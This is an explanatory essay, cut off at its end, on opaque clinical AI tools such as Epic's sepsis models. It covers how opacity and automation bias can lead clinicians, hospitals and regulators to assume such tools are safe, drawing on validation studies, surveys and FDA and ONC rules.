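# Opaque clinical AI and unfounded assumptions of safety

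## What does it mean to call a clinical AI tool opaque?

Clinical AI tools are computer programs that help doctors, nurses and hospital managers detect disease, estimate risk or choose a treatment. Their behaviour comes largely from patterns in past data, whereas older medical software followed rules that programmers wrote. A tool is opaque when the people relying on it cannot find out how it reaches its results. For example, a radiologist who sees a box around a shadow on a chest scan, or a nurse who sees a sepsis score of 34, must decide whether to act on that result without being able to trace how the tool calculated it.

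The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the AI-based medical devices it has authorised for sale, titled *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. The list had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The true number is probably higher, because the agency finds devices mainly by searching their public summaries for AI-related terms and does not describe the list as comprehensive. Most of the growth is recent, with 6 authorisations in 2015 and 335 in 2025, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

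### Image readers, risk scores and language models

Image readers take a scan, a photograph or a microscope slide and return a label, an outline or a probability. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the 1,614 listed devices. Modern image readers are mostly deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. They can contain many millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels people have given to a set of examples.

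Risk scores turn entries in a patient's record into a number. The best-studied example concerns sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018 and a revised version in 2022. Both recalculate each patient's score, from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that Epic counted 731 hospitals using the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one.

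Language models can produce text that summarises a record, answers a clinical question or proposes a treatment. For example, OncoFlow, a British cancer tool, extracts facts from the patient's notes and then matches them to treatments in published guidelines. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), used it as the test case at a 2025 workshop, covered in the agency's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*. Tools of this kind accept almost any input and can give different answers to similar questions. Their behaviour can also change when someone alters the underlying model or the standing instructions around it, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), which summarises an FDA paper from August 2026. When it published that paper, the FDA warned that such devices may bring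 risks that other software does not. By Mesko's own reading of the entries, no device on the list uses generative AI, but in 2025 the FDA was still looking for a way to tag devices built on language models.

### Complexity, secrecy and missing information

People often call an opaque model a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term both for a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and for one that its owner keeps secret. A third obstacle for clinicians is a lack of information about a tool's training data, current version or testing.

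Complexity is the hardest of these to remove. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) notes that a programmer can in principle describe the workings of even the most elaborate algorithm completely, but the description may be too unwieldy for anyone to understand. A company could therefore publish every weight in its X-ray network and the network would remain opaque. A reader could check each multiplication and still not know why the network labeled a particular scan "pneumonia".

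A simple model can be opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Epic's first sepsis model was a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each of the patient's measurements by a fixed weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. The penalty keeps the weights small during training so that the model does not fit chance patterns. Anyone with the weights could work out a score on a calculator, but Epic treats the model as proprietary, so its simplicity is of little use to the nurse who receives the alert. The 2022 version uses gradient-boosted trees, a large set of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. This version is also proprietary, and it would probably still be very hard to follow if Epic published it.

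Someone who has a tool's formula may still lack information that matters. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that American judges use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The score does not account for the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know they have to. Public information is also limited in medicine, where the FDA states that its published summaries leave out most of what a manufacturer may submit.

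A clinical AI tool built on a language model can be opaque even to its manufacturer. Many companies build on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model trained by another firm. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), that model affects which requests the finished device refuses, how it formats its output and when its version changes, yet the device maker may have limited access to information about it. When the device makes an error, it becomes difficult to tell whether the fault lies in the device or the foundation model, according to Mondaq.

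These kinds of opacity have different remedies. A contract or a law can compel a vendor to disclose a formula, and good documentation can supply the history of training and testing, but neither makes a neural network easier to follow. A tool can also be opaque to some people and not to others. A vendor's engineers may know what the hospital cannot find out, although participants in the MHRA workshop pointed out that even the developers do not fully understand some systems.

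### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

Authors use "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently, which causes a good deal of the apparent disagreement in the field. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) gives definitions that are about as useful as any. Transparency is the degree to which a maker clearly communicates appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and logic. Interpretability is the degree to which a human can understand the model's internal workings. Explainability covers techniques for making a complex model's results understandable, typically after the model has produced them.

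Other sources define these terms differently. A technical standard that the MHRA report cites calls an AI system explainable if the system itself presents the important factors behind a decision in a form humans can understand. Blackman and Veerapen call any tool explainable if the patient or the care team can understand its reasons, which includes simple models that need no added explanation. Rudin thinks no all-purpose definition of interpretability is possible, because what counts as understandable varies with the field. For tables of meaningful measurements, Rudin treats a small number of variables as a useful guide to interpretability, since people can handle only about seven things at once.

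The two most useful terms for clinical purposes are "interpretable model" and "post hoc explanation". An interpretable model, such as a short decision tree, is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. A post hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's result, produced by a separate method or after the fact. A familiar example is the heat map, which colours the parts of an image by how much they mattered to the result.

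Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all patients, and a local one describes why it gave a particular result for a particular patient. Delegates at the MHRA workshop thought global explanations were more useful to regulators and local ones more useful to clinicians. Abgrall and colleagues recount a case that shows what a global view can uncover. Researchers had built a model to predict deaths in intensive care from a very large set of recorded variables, without first selecting among them. On closer inspection, they found that a visit from a priest strongly predicted imminent death. The pattern was real in those data, but the predictions could go wrong if the hospital changed its visiting practices.

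An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what drove the model's output, and plausible if it sounds right to its reader. It can have either property without the other. Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotics as one of its predictors, so a score could rise partly because a doctor already suspected infection and had prescribed them. Suppose a display attributed such a rise to fever and a fast pulse. Most clinicians would find that explanation plausible, but it would be unfaithful because it omitted the antibiotics.

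An explanation that predicts a model's output well can still be wrong about how the model works, because an approximation can reach nearly the same answers from different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple approximation of COMPAS that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

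### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a tool, while reliance is what people do with it. A doctor may distrust an alert and follow it anyway because hospital protocol requires it, or trust a tool and never use it. Abgrall and colleagues cite a survey in which 71% of intensive care professionals were unsure or disagreed that AI can be used reliably in their decisions. This result measures trust; to measure reliance, a researcher would have to observe how often the same people change a treatment after the software advises them to.

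Over-reliance means following a tool's advice when the advice is wrong. Much of it comes from automation bias, the tendency to favour automated advice over contrary evidence or one's own correct judgement. Participants at the MHRA workshop worried about "blind trust", which seems to cover both the attitude and the behaviour.

### Why an accurate tool may not be a safe one

Three measures describe how often an alert is right, and one evaluation illustrates them. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined a year of alerts from Epic's first sepsis model, covering 145,885 patient visits to two emergency departments in Houston. It counted an alert as correct if sepsis began within six hours after it.

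| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 550 | 6,633 |
| No alert | 3,180 | 135,522 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition for whom the tool gives an alert, here 550 out of 3,730, or 14.7%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom the tool gives no alert, here 95.3%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here about one in thirteen.

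The correct results in the table add up to an overall accuracy of 93%, but a tool that never gave an alert would have been right for 97% of the same visits, because sepsis is rare. The results also depend heavily on the time window. When Ostermayer and colleagues counted sepsis at any point in the hospital stay, sensitivity rose to 41.5% and positive predictive value to 31.4%, with the same alerts.

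Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. Wong and colleagues tested Epic's second model in four health systems, setting the threshold in each so that the alert would identify 60% of sepsis cases. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, specificity was 96% and one alert in five was correct. At Oregon Health & Science University, specificity was only 88%, but one alert in four was correct because sepsis was more than three times as common among its patients. The threshold ranged from 14 to 37 points across the four sites, so a score of 20 would have set off an alert only in Michigan.

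A tool's safety also depends on what its errors lead to and whether someone else notices them, which these percentages don't measure. A missed case of sepsis can delay treatment that would have saved the patient, but it does little harm if a doctor corrects the error at once. A false alarm may take a few minutes of a nurse's time or lead to unnecessary antibiotics, and after enough of them staff will learn to ignore the true alarms. Even a correct alert does little good if doctors already know the patient has sepsis. In Houston, half of the alerts for septic patients came after sepsis had begun, and doctors were often treating it without any prompting.

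Errors may also affect some patients more than others. The Houston patients were mostly Hispanic or Black and comparatively poor, and Ostermayer and colleagues think they probably differed substantially from the patients whose records Epic used to build the model. A tool can be accurate for reasons that will not hold elsewhere. Abgrall and colleagues describe chest X-ray models for COVID-19 whose results depended partly on the patient's position and on the letter "R" that technicians use to mark the right side.

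Finally, a correct output has to improve a patient's care. An author quoted by Blackman and Veerapen argues that good accuracy is far from enough for this, because people respond differently to an algorithm's output than to their own judgement or a colleague's advice. There is little direct evidence on whether AI devices improve care. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. Lunde could link 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, and found 3 whose evaluation covered outcomes such as death, illness or readmission.

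### An invented sepsis alert

Consider a hypothetical sepsis alert whose vendor advertises a sensitivity of 85%. Throughout the day, the software recalculates a score for every patient from vital signs, laboratory results and doctors' orders. When the score crosses a threshold, an alert appears on the nurse's and doctor's screens. The vendor keeps the formula secret, and its brochure does not list the hospitals that supplied the training data.

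Suppose that 40 of the next 1,000 patients develop sepsis. If the advertised figure holds, the software will give an alert for 34 of them and miss 6. Clinicians cannot tell from that figure which 6 will be missed, whether the 34 alerts will come early enough to be useful, or how many false alarms there will be. The software would give 48 false alarms among the other 960 patients if its specificity were 95%, and 192 if it were 80%. The advertised figure could be accurate in either case, although the nurses' workload would be very different.

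The advertised figure also may not hold for patients other than those on whom the vendor measured it. The usual check is external validation, which means testing a model on patients from places or periods that did not supply its training data. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three such studies of Epic's first sepsis model, covering 922,754 patients. It used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, where chance would give 0.5. The pooled AUROC was 0.65, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported from three sites.

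## How can not understanding a tool lead its users to think it safe?

The doctors and nurses who receive the invented sepsis alert cannot inspect its formula, and few will read a validation study. They still have to decide how much weight to give each score, so they go by what they can see. The tool has official approval, the vendor is well known, colleagues use it, the brochure lists a high accuracy figure, and past alerts have often been right.

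Suppose a junior doctor on a busy ward sees a score of 12 for a feverish patient, well below the alert threshold. She cannot tell which of the patient's symptoms went into the score, so she cannot judge the score itself and judges the tool instead. She reasons that the tool is probably good because the hospital bought it and everyone uses it, so the score is probably right and the blood test can wait. If the patient recovers, her confidence in the tool grows a little. It may grow even if the patient has sepsis, because the colleague who diagnoses it that evening has no particular reason to look up the afternoon's score. As her confidence grows, she checks less often and so finds fewer of the tool's errors.

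Each step is fairly reasonable, and people reason this way about most instruments they use. The weakness is that the starting evidence covers much less than the conclusion.

### What users go by

Official approval applies to a stated use and rests on evidence the doctor has not seen. A vendor may owe its reputation to other products. Colleagues' use of a tool is weak evidence that it is safe if they have not checked it and are also relying on the approval and the vendor's name. A published accuracy figure is an average over other patients, often at other hospitals.

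Clinicians do seem to rely on this kind of evidence. Khumalo and Alaqra (2026), in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, interviewed 18 people who work in cancer care and one developer of medical AI. The interviewees said their trust came from earlier experience with such tools, scientific studies, certification and thorough local evaluation. Informal talk among colleagues about which tools worked best also made them more accepting. Some asked why they should trust AI less than the many other machines they already depended on. Local evaluation is probably the best of these grounds for trust, but it can also fail. One institution validated a commercial product before buying it and still got too many false positives once staff began to use it.

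Time saved is a poor guide to safety, yet in one survey it correlated with trust in AI about as strongly as understanding did. *ROECSG report* (Sohn, Knill and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 people in radiation oncology, the treatment of cancer with radiation. Trust had a correlation of 0.57 with perceived time savings and 0.51 with self-rated understanding, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Sohn and colleagues describe a "trust-understanding gap" and conclude that trust comes from useful experience rather than technical comprehension. Their figures support this only weakly, because the two correlations did not differ significantly and average trust (3.55 on a six-point scale) was almost the same as average understanding (3.44). The gap between understanding and enthusiasm was wider, since 89% of respondents welcomed more AI. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing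 list and a conference, and most of the AI users had software that outlines organs on a scan, where users can see and correct errors.

A tool's past correct results mislead most when a patient is unusual. Health Education England, then the body responsible for training National Health Service (NHS) staff in England, gives the example of a tool that looks for lung tumours on X-rays but was trained on no images of patients who had had a lobe of the lung removed. A doctor could infer very little about such a patient from years of good results on ordinary chests. Similarly, in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (Nouis, Uren and Jariwala, 2025), a study of 40 staff at one NHS trust, a radiology specialist said their AI caught typical tumours but missed rare ones.

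Some tools also display a confidence level, which may further reassure users. If a tool attaches 80% certainty to a group of answers, about 80% of them should be correct. Health Education England notes that deep neural networks often fail this test, so only 70% of those answers might be correct. They can also give a wrong answer with high certainty when the patient differs greatly from those in the training data.

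### Epistemic authority

A stronger claim is that opacity itself adds to a tool's authority. An epistemic authority is a source that people believe because they think it is better placed to know than they are. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes how writers on medical ethics apply this idea to AI. The size of a tool's database and the training behind it give people a reason to think its output is correct. Several of these writers expect this authority to be especially strong with black boxes, whose users may feel compelled to follow the output, and they fear that this will encourage automation bias.

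A tool can gain authority by giving no reasons, because reasons give a listener something to correct. If a colleague suspects sepsis because of a blood result, the doctor can reply that the sample is two days old. If a tool gives her only a score of 34, she has no reasoning to check. According to the review *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, two experienced doctors who disagree are trained to explain their reasoning to each other and may find each other's errors, but it is unclear how much weight an algorithm's answer should carry when a doctor disagrees with it.

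The form of the output also matters. Doctors are used to test results, which they weigh against everything else they know about the patient. According to Health Education England, a risk score or suggested diagnosis can look more like the end of that process, because the tool may already have weighed some of the same facts. Suppose a family doctor photographs a mole on a patient with a strong family history of skin cancer, and the software returns "benign". That answer is fairly reassuring if the software took the history into account, but if it used only the photograph, the doctor still has to allow for the history. An opaque tool may leave her unable to tell which it did. Health Education England's interviewees suggested treating such an output like a report from an outside specialist who has seen only part of the patient's file. This seems sensible, although the doctor would still need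 to know which part the tool had used.

Time pressure and a heavy workload may make clinicians more likely to follow the tool, because disagreeing with it carefully takes time. Health Education England's interviewees thought clinicians short of time, especially those at the limits of their expertise, might prefer a single decisive answer over a probability.

Overriding the tool can also feel risky. Blackman and Veerapen describe the complaint that clinicians are liable for the errors of a black box they cannot interpret, yet cannot easily justify contradicting it because it gives no reasoning for them to refute. A doctor who follows an approved tool into a mistake can at least point to the tool, but if she overrides it and is wrong, she can cite only her own judgement. Opponents of this view reply that the tool is one part of a wider assessment, so a doctor can justify her decision from the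 rest of it.

The staff Nouis and colleagues interviewed did not think following the tool would protect them. One junior doctor feared that patients would blame the doctor, not the system, if the AI led to invasive tests that proved unnecessary. At the same trust, an administrator described logging every recommendation and whether staff followed or overrode it, to find errors by the software and its users. Such a log also makes every override visible, which might discourage a nervous junior doctor from overriding the tool.

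Most of this is argument, and one trial that Hildt describes is evidence against it. Developers in Copenhagen had built software that listened to emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher, without explanation, when it detected a likely cardiac arrest. In tests on recorded calls, it identified more arrests than the dispatchers did, and sooner, though a smaller share of its identifications were correct. Dispatchers work under severe time pressure, so by this argument they should have followed the software. In a randomised trial on live calls, however, they seem to have largely ignored it, and they did not recognise significantly more arrests with its help than without it. Nobody has studied why, but Hildt suggests poor training, distrust of an unexplained alert and the number of false alarms, and adds that the alert was easy to ignore because it sounded so rarely.

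Most of the writers covered by the review of physicians' competencies also expect doctors to keep their epistemic authority and to remain responsible for decisions even when they delegate tasks to AI. That is partly a view about who ought to decide, and a tired doctor may still defer to the software.

### Why a year without reports is weak evidence

Users may also be reassured when they hear of no problems. Suppose the hospital with the invented alert has 100 cases of sepsis a year. The tool will miss 15 of them if it performs as advertised and 40 if it is poor. Suppose also that staff trace 2% of the misses to the tool and report them.

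| | Tool as advertised | Poor tool |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases in a year | 15 | 40 |
| Expected reports | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Chance of no report | 74% | 45% |

The last row follows from the assumption that each miss has a 98% chance of going unreported, independently of the others. The chance that all 15 go unreported is 0.98¹⁵, or about 0.74. For 40 misses it is about 0.45.

A hospital manager might begin the year thinking that the tool is equally likely to be good or poor. If 100 hospitals had the good tool and 100 had the poor one, about 74 of the first group and 45 of the second would have no reports by the end of the year. Of those 119 hospitals, 74 have the good tool, so a manager who has received no reports should raise her confidence that hers is good from 50% to about 62%. A second year without reports would bring it to 73%, and she would need six such years in all to pass 95%. The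 vendor may well have changed the model by then, as Epic did with its sepsis model after four years.

The 2% figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If staff reported one miss in five, the poor tool would lead to about eight reports a year and would almost never go a year without one, so a year without reports would be strong evidence that the tool was good. People who treat the absence of reports as strong evidence are mistakenly assuming that reporting works that well.

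Staff are likely to report few of the cases a tool misses. A false alarm appears on the screen and annoys someone, but a miss changes nothing on the screen. To report a miss, a member of staff must learn that the patient had sepsis, check whether an alert appeared in time, decide that one should have, and think it worth reporting. A tool that rarely gives any alert will therefore attract few complaints, however many cases it misses. Staff may also overlook the same patients as the software, in which case nobody present at the time can report the miss. In the Copenhagen trial, according to Hildt, the dispatchers and the software missed the same patients, although the software missed fewer.

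This calculation would also apply to a tool with a published formula, but opacity makes matters worse by removing some of the ways people find faults. A doctor using an interpretable score might notice that the result was low because the software had counted a missing blood test as normal, and could report the fault before it hurt anyone. If the score is secret or very complicated, she can usually recognise an error only by its outcome. Checking the tool directly would be far more informative than waiting. Someone who compared the records of 20 sepsis patients with the tool's log would expect to find 3 misses from the good tool and 8 from the poor one.

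### What clinicians say about opaque tools

On 18 March 2025, the MHRA held an online workshop on explainability as part of the AI Airlock, a programme in which the regulator and outside experts examine real products together. Participants from the NHS, government, universities and industry warned that poor explainability may lead to blind trust, which limits users' ability to make informed decisions, particularly when the data are incomplete or flawed. They said that users who do not understand a tool may also lose trust in it and stop engaging with it, particularly when its results differ from what they expected. They also warned of automation bias and defensive medicine, in which doctors choose tests or treatments to protect themselves from blame. Some noted that clinicians may begin to doubt their own judgement when they override an AI.

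These warnings are expert opinion. The MHRA states that the report is not its formal policy, and the report doesn't measure how often either reaction occurs. Taken together, the warnings are hard to prove wrong, because they fit both users who trust the tool and users who distrust it. They are useful only with some explanation of which users will react in which way.

Interviews and surveys offer more evidence that clinicians are wary of opaque AI than that they assume it is safe. In a 2022 survey by van de Sande and colleagues, 71% of intensive care staff doubted or were unsure that AI can be used reliably in their decisions. Abgrall and colleagues suggest that the reasons may include distrust of black boxes and ordinary caution about anything new.

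*Role of artificial intelligence in pediatric intensive care*, a survey of children's intensive care staff in Saudi Arabia, found that 77.3% would partly trust a decision made by AI, 13.6% would trust it completely and 9.1% were sceptical. Despite the apparent contradiction, this survey and the previous one may describe rather similar attitudes, because a person with mixed feelings might well choose "partly trust" in this survey and "unsure" in the other.

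The largest of these surveys, *Perceptions on artificial intelligence among anaesthesia and intensive care professionals* (Theilen, Kramer and colleagues, 2026), asked directly about opacity. It analysed 510 questionnaires from 2023, mostly from Europe. Of the respondents, 68.4% would refuse to use a decision-support tool whose rule they could not transparently reproduce. Yet 94.7% were willing to use AI decision support in general, and 92.7% thought it would help them make reliable treatment choices. These percentages include people who only "somewhat" agreed. The respondents may also have been unusually interested in the subject, since the first invitation alone went to almost 39,000 people.

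Saying that they would refuse to use an opaque tool may not predict very well what people do. When Theilen and colleagues asked respondents for examples of AI they had met at work, one of the two most frequent answers was the Hypotension Prediction Index, which forecasts low blood pressure from the shape of the arterial pulse wave. Abgrall and colleagues cite the same product as lacking a straightforward physiological explanation for its output.

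In an interview, a biomedical scientist told Nouis and colleagues about software that flagged an odd pattern in a patient's red blood cells, suggesting a rare anaemia, but did not show what was abnormal. The team investigated by hand and remained unsure how far to trust the software. In this case, the lack of an explanation led the team to check more rather than less. Others at the trust worried about opacity most in rare or complex cases.

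Many of the cancer specialists whom Khumalo and Alaqra interviewed were less troubled. Several thought transparency mattered less for images, because they could look at the same scan and decide whether they agreed. But this safeguard works only if they assess the scan themselves. One interviewee had seen colleagues "just buy the AI's decision" instead of trusting their own assessment, and others said it was easier to click and move on than to verify a result. Some said that people who began as sceptics later felt uneasy if the AI had not also reviewed an examination.

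Respondents tend to describe themselves as careful and to worry about other people. In the survey by Theilen and colleagues, 81.4% feared that clinicians would come to accept AI recommendations without reflection. An interviewee in the cancer study was sure they would never trust a tool blindly. Both the fear and the confidence may be justified, but people are poor judges of their own automation bias.

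### Who trusts too much, and who too little

The user's expertise probably matters most. Health Education England reports that clinicians are more likely to trust AI on matters outside their own specialty, while specialists question it more than generalists or junior colleagues do. People it interviewed feared that juniors deciding about unfamiliar conditions would accept the tool's support too willingly. This fits the idea of epistemic authority, because a person who knows little about a subject has good reason to think the tool is more reliable than her own judgment, but she is also least able to notice its errors.

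Specialists can make the opposite error and trust a tool too little. Some interviewees thought AI suggestions were at best equal to their own judgement, but Health Education England points out that experts seldom perform as well on a tiring shift as they do in a trial. A specialist who dismisses an accurate tool may lose a useful check. Higher stakes also seem to make staff more cautious. Interviewees expected them to accept software that only reorders a queue of cases more readily than software that affects treatment.

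The effect of familiarity is less clear. In the survey by Theilen and colleagues, respondents who had already encountered AI at work were less likely to reject a tool with an unreproducible rule (odds ratio 0.4) and worried less that inaccurate results would mislead them. Experience may have reassured them, rightly or wrongly, or people who dislike such tools may have avoided them. Among the radiation oncology staff surveyed by Sohn and colleagues, users and non-users of AI did not differ significantly in trust. Health Education England warns that a little familiarity can be dangerous if it leads people to prefer AI unquestioningly. Some of the cancer specialists, however, said that knowing more about technology had made them more critical.

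Time pressure, too, seems to have contradictory effects. It features in most accounts of over-trust, yet the Copenhagen dispatchers ignored their alert. Both could be explained if people in a hurry do whatever takes the least effort, which depends on the tool. A radiologist can accept a finished reading with one click. A dispatcher who accepts an alert has to start resuscitation instructions and send an ambulance, while ignoring it takes no work.

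If that is right, the same doctor could trust the invented sepsis tool too much and too little on the same shift. An alert means blood tests, antibiotics and a form, so she has a motive to doubt it, especially after several false alarms. A low score requires no action, and she may accept it without noticing that she has relied on the tool. The surveys can't show whether this happens, because their questions were about AI in general and not about what people do when no alert appears.

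## What has been checked when a hospital adopts an AI tool?

The junior doctor let a blood test wait partly because her hospital had bought the sepsis tool. A committee of managers, senior clinicians and IT staff usually makes that decision, and it relies in turn on the vendor and the regulator. It can see that the tool is on the market, that the vendor reports good accuracy and that other hospitals use it. The vendor sells the tool as an aid to clinical judgement and relies on clinicians, including the junior doctor, to catch its errors.

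When a regulator, a hospital and a doctor each rely on another's check, it can seem to them that there are several layers of protection. Suppose each of them, working independently, would find the fault in 70 of every 100 faulty tools. Only about 3 of the 100 would get past all three. But if the hospital accepts the regulator's verdict and the doctor accepts the hospital's, 30 will get past. If the regulator hasn't checked the tools either, all 100 will.

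| Who | What they usually check | What they tend to leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Accuracy on the records available during development | Accuracy at this hospital, and what staff do with the output |
| FDA, for tools that need its clearance | The maker's evidence for a stated use | Local accuracy, and most changes in performance after sale |
| Hospital | Cost, data security and fit with its record system, and sometimes accuracy on its own patients | The quality of the training data and the original tests |
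| Clinician | Whether a result fits the patient | The overall error rate, and patients for whom no alert appears |

### What the people in the chain assume

*Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022) reports 2019 interviews with 26 patients, hospital staff, developers and regulators about an imagined intensive care pump that would adjust a patient's insulin by itself. Participants who liked the idea often added that a technology already in use must be safe. One patient thought people would accept almost anything the NHS endorsed. That trust depends on the institution and would be the same however good the pump was.

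A developer of medical devices expected nurses to become more like control-room staff at a nuclear power plant, who monitor a system rather than operate it. A member of the hospital's education staff feared that nurses would instead glance at such a pump, assume it was working and move on. According to Sujan and colleagues, participants also described contact between manufacturers and users as sporadic, often occurring only after something had gone wrong. With so little contact, a manufacturer would have little chance to learn whether clinicians were catching its product's errors.

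The sample was small and the pump did not exist, so the interviews cannot show how common these views are. *AI in Healthcare* (2025), a later American study, found similar weaknesses in how hospitals choose real tools. Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, which advises the state's legislature, reviewed the literature and interviewed experts for the study. Health care providers called good governance of AI a priority, but in practice it was voluntary and varied between institutions. The commission warned that users of black boxes may come to rely heavily on developers' claims about accuracy. It also said that a "human in the loop", meaning a clinician who reviews the output, is not a sufficient safeguard in itself.

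### What FDA clearance establishes

Most AI devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer must show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA reserves the word "approval" for a more demanding process that covers the riskiest devices, so hospital staff who call a tool "FDA-approved" often overstate what the agency did.

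The maker of a program that marks possible tumours on lung scans might test it on several hundred stored scans that experts have already read. The maker would count the tumours the program finds and the false marks it makes, then compare the results with those of the predicate, a similar device already on the market. FDA staff review this evidence for the stated patients and users, but they do not run the program on scans from every hospital that might buy it.

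An administrator can fairly conclude that the regulator found the manufacturer's evidence good enough for a particular use, but not that patients do better with the device. In The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), the company founder Michael Craige writes that under 2% of authorised AI devices have support from randomised trials, which fits Lunde's finding that very few had trials measuring patient outcomes. Craige also cites a 2025 analysis in which most public summaries of 510(k) clearances lacked details of the study design, the sample size and the patients' demographics. Without those details, an administrator may be unable to tell whether the test patients resembled her own.

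Clearance is also weak evidence of how a device will perform years later. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, but people can easily blame the disease for harm caused by a missed diagnosis. The FDA has asked for public comment on how to measure performance in real use, and Craige describes that work as preliminary.

Clearance does not require the manufacturer to explain individual results, so a neural network that nobody can follow can obtain it if the evidence of its performance is good enough. But for some other software, American law treats a clinician's ability to review the reasoning as grounds for less oversight.

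### The exemption for advice a clinician can review

In 2016 Congress removed certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA explains how it interprets the change in non-binding guidance, most recently in the version of 29 January 2026, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory instrument or patient monitor.
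- It works with medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct her judgement.
- Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Under the last condition, the legal boundary depends partly on whether the software appears explainable. The FDA recommends that the maker meet this condition by stating who should use the software and for which patients, and by listing the information it needs. The maker should also describe in plain language how the software generally reaches recommendations, what data its developers used and how well it did in clinical studies. For each patient, the output should show relevant unknowns, such as missing or unexpected values.

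These recommendations apply however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary. The general description can name "AI/ML techniques" as the method, with as much detail as the user needs. A neural network that uses only laboratory results and diagnoses might therefore qualify if its documentation were good, even though no doctor could trace how it reached a particular score. But the FDA adds that seeing how the logic applied to the patient will help the doctor, and that some developers may need to test whether users can carry out the review.

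Companies generally decide for themselves whether their products are exempt, and an exempt product needs no FDA submission. A tool whose advice looks easy for doctors to review can therefore reach hospitals with less outside scrutiny than other tools. This is reasonable if doctors do review the advice. But the law refers to whether the maker intends doctors to be able to review it, so a tool does not lose its exemption merely because busy doctors accept its suggestions without checking them. A plausible explanation could also help a tool look reviewable even if the explanation does not match how the tool reached its advice.

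The FDA has tried to limit this risk by excluding software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, reasoning that the professional will probably have no time to check the basis for the software's advice. It cites automation bias, which it says can lead people to follow wrong advice or to do nothing because no prompt appeared. The junior doctor made the second error. In its 2022 guidance, the agency treated urgency as a reason for software to fail the third condition, but it now treats urgency as a reason to fail the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the practical effect is the same and that the agency still has not defined "time-critical".

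The FDA gives the example of software that estimates a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against this software, but would regulate it if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. The invented sepsis alert would probably need clearance too, because it calls for urgent treatment. A score that ranks patients by their chance of returning to hospital within a month might not need it.

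An administrator therefore needs to ask whether the FDA reviewed each tool and, if not, why. Craige notes that hospital-built models and generative AI assistants also frequently fall outside the agency's jurisdiction. In those cases, a hospital would be wrong to assume that the FDA had checked the tool.

### The end of the federal model card

Hospitals have briefly had another source of information about tools inside their electronic records. A federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies record software, and its *HTI-1 Final Rule* reports that more than 96% of American hospitals have certified products. Since January 2025, the rule has required vendors to give users 31 facts, or "source attributes", about each predictive tool, together known as a model card. These include who developed and funded the tool, its intended patients,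 training data, known risks, external validation and maintenance plan. Vendors also had to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

The rule covered tools whether or not the FDA regulated them. But according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, it did not cover predictive tools that a vendor's customers developed or installed themselves outside the certified product.

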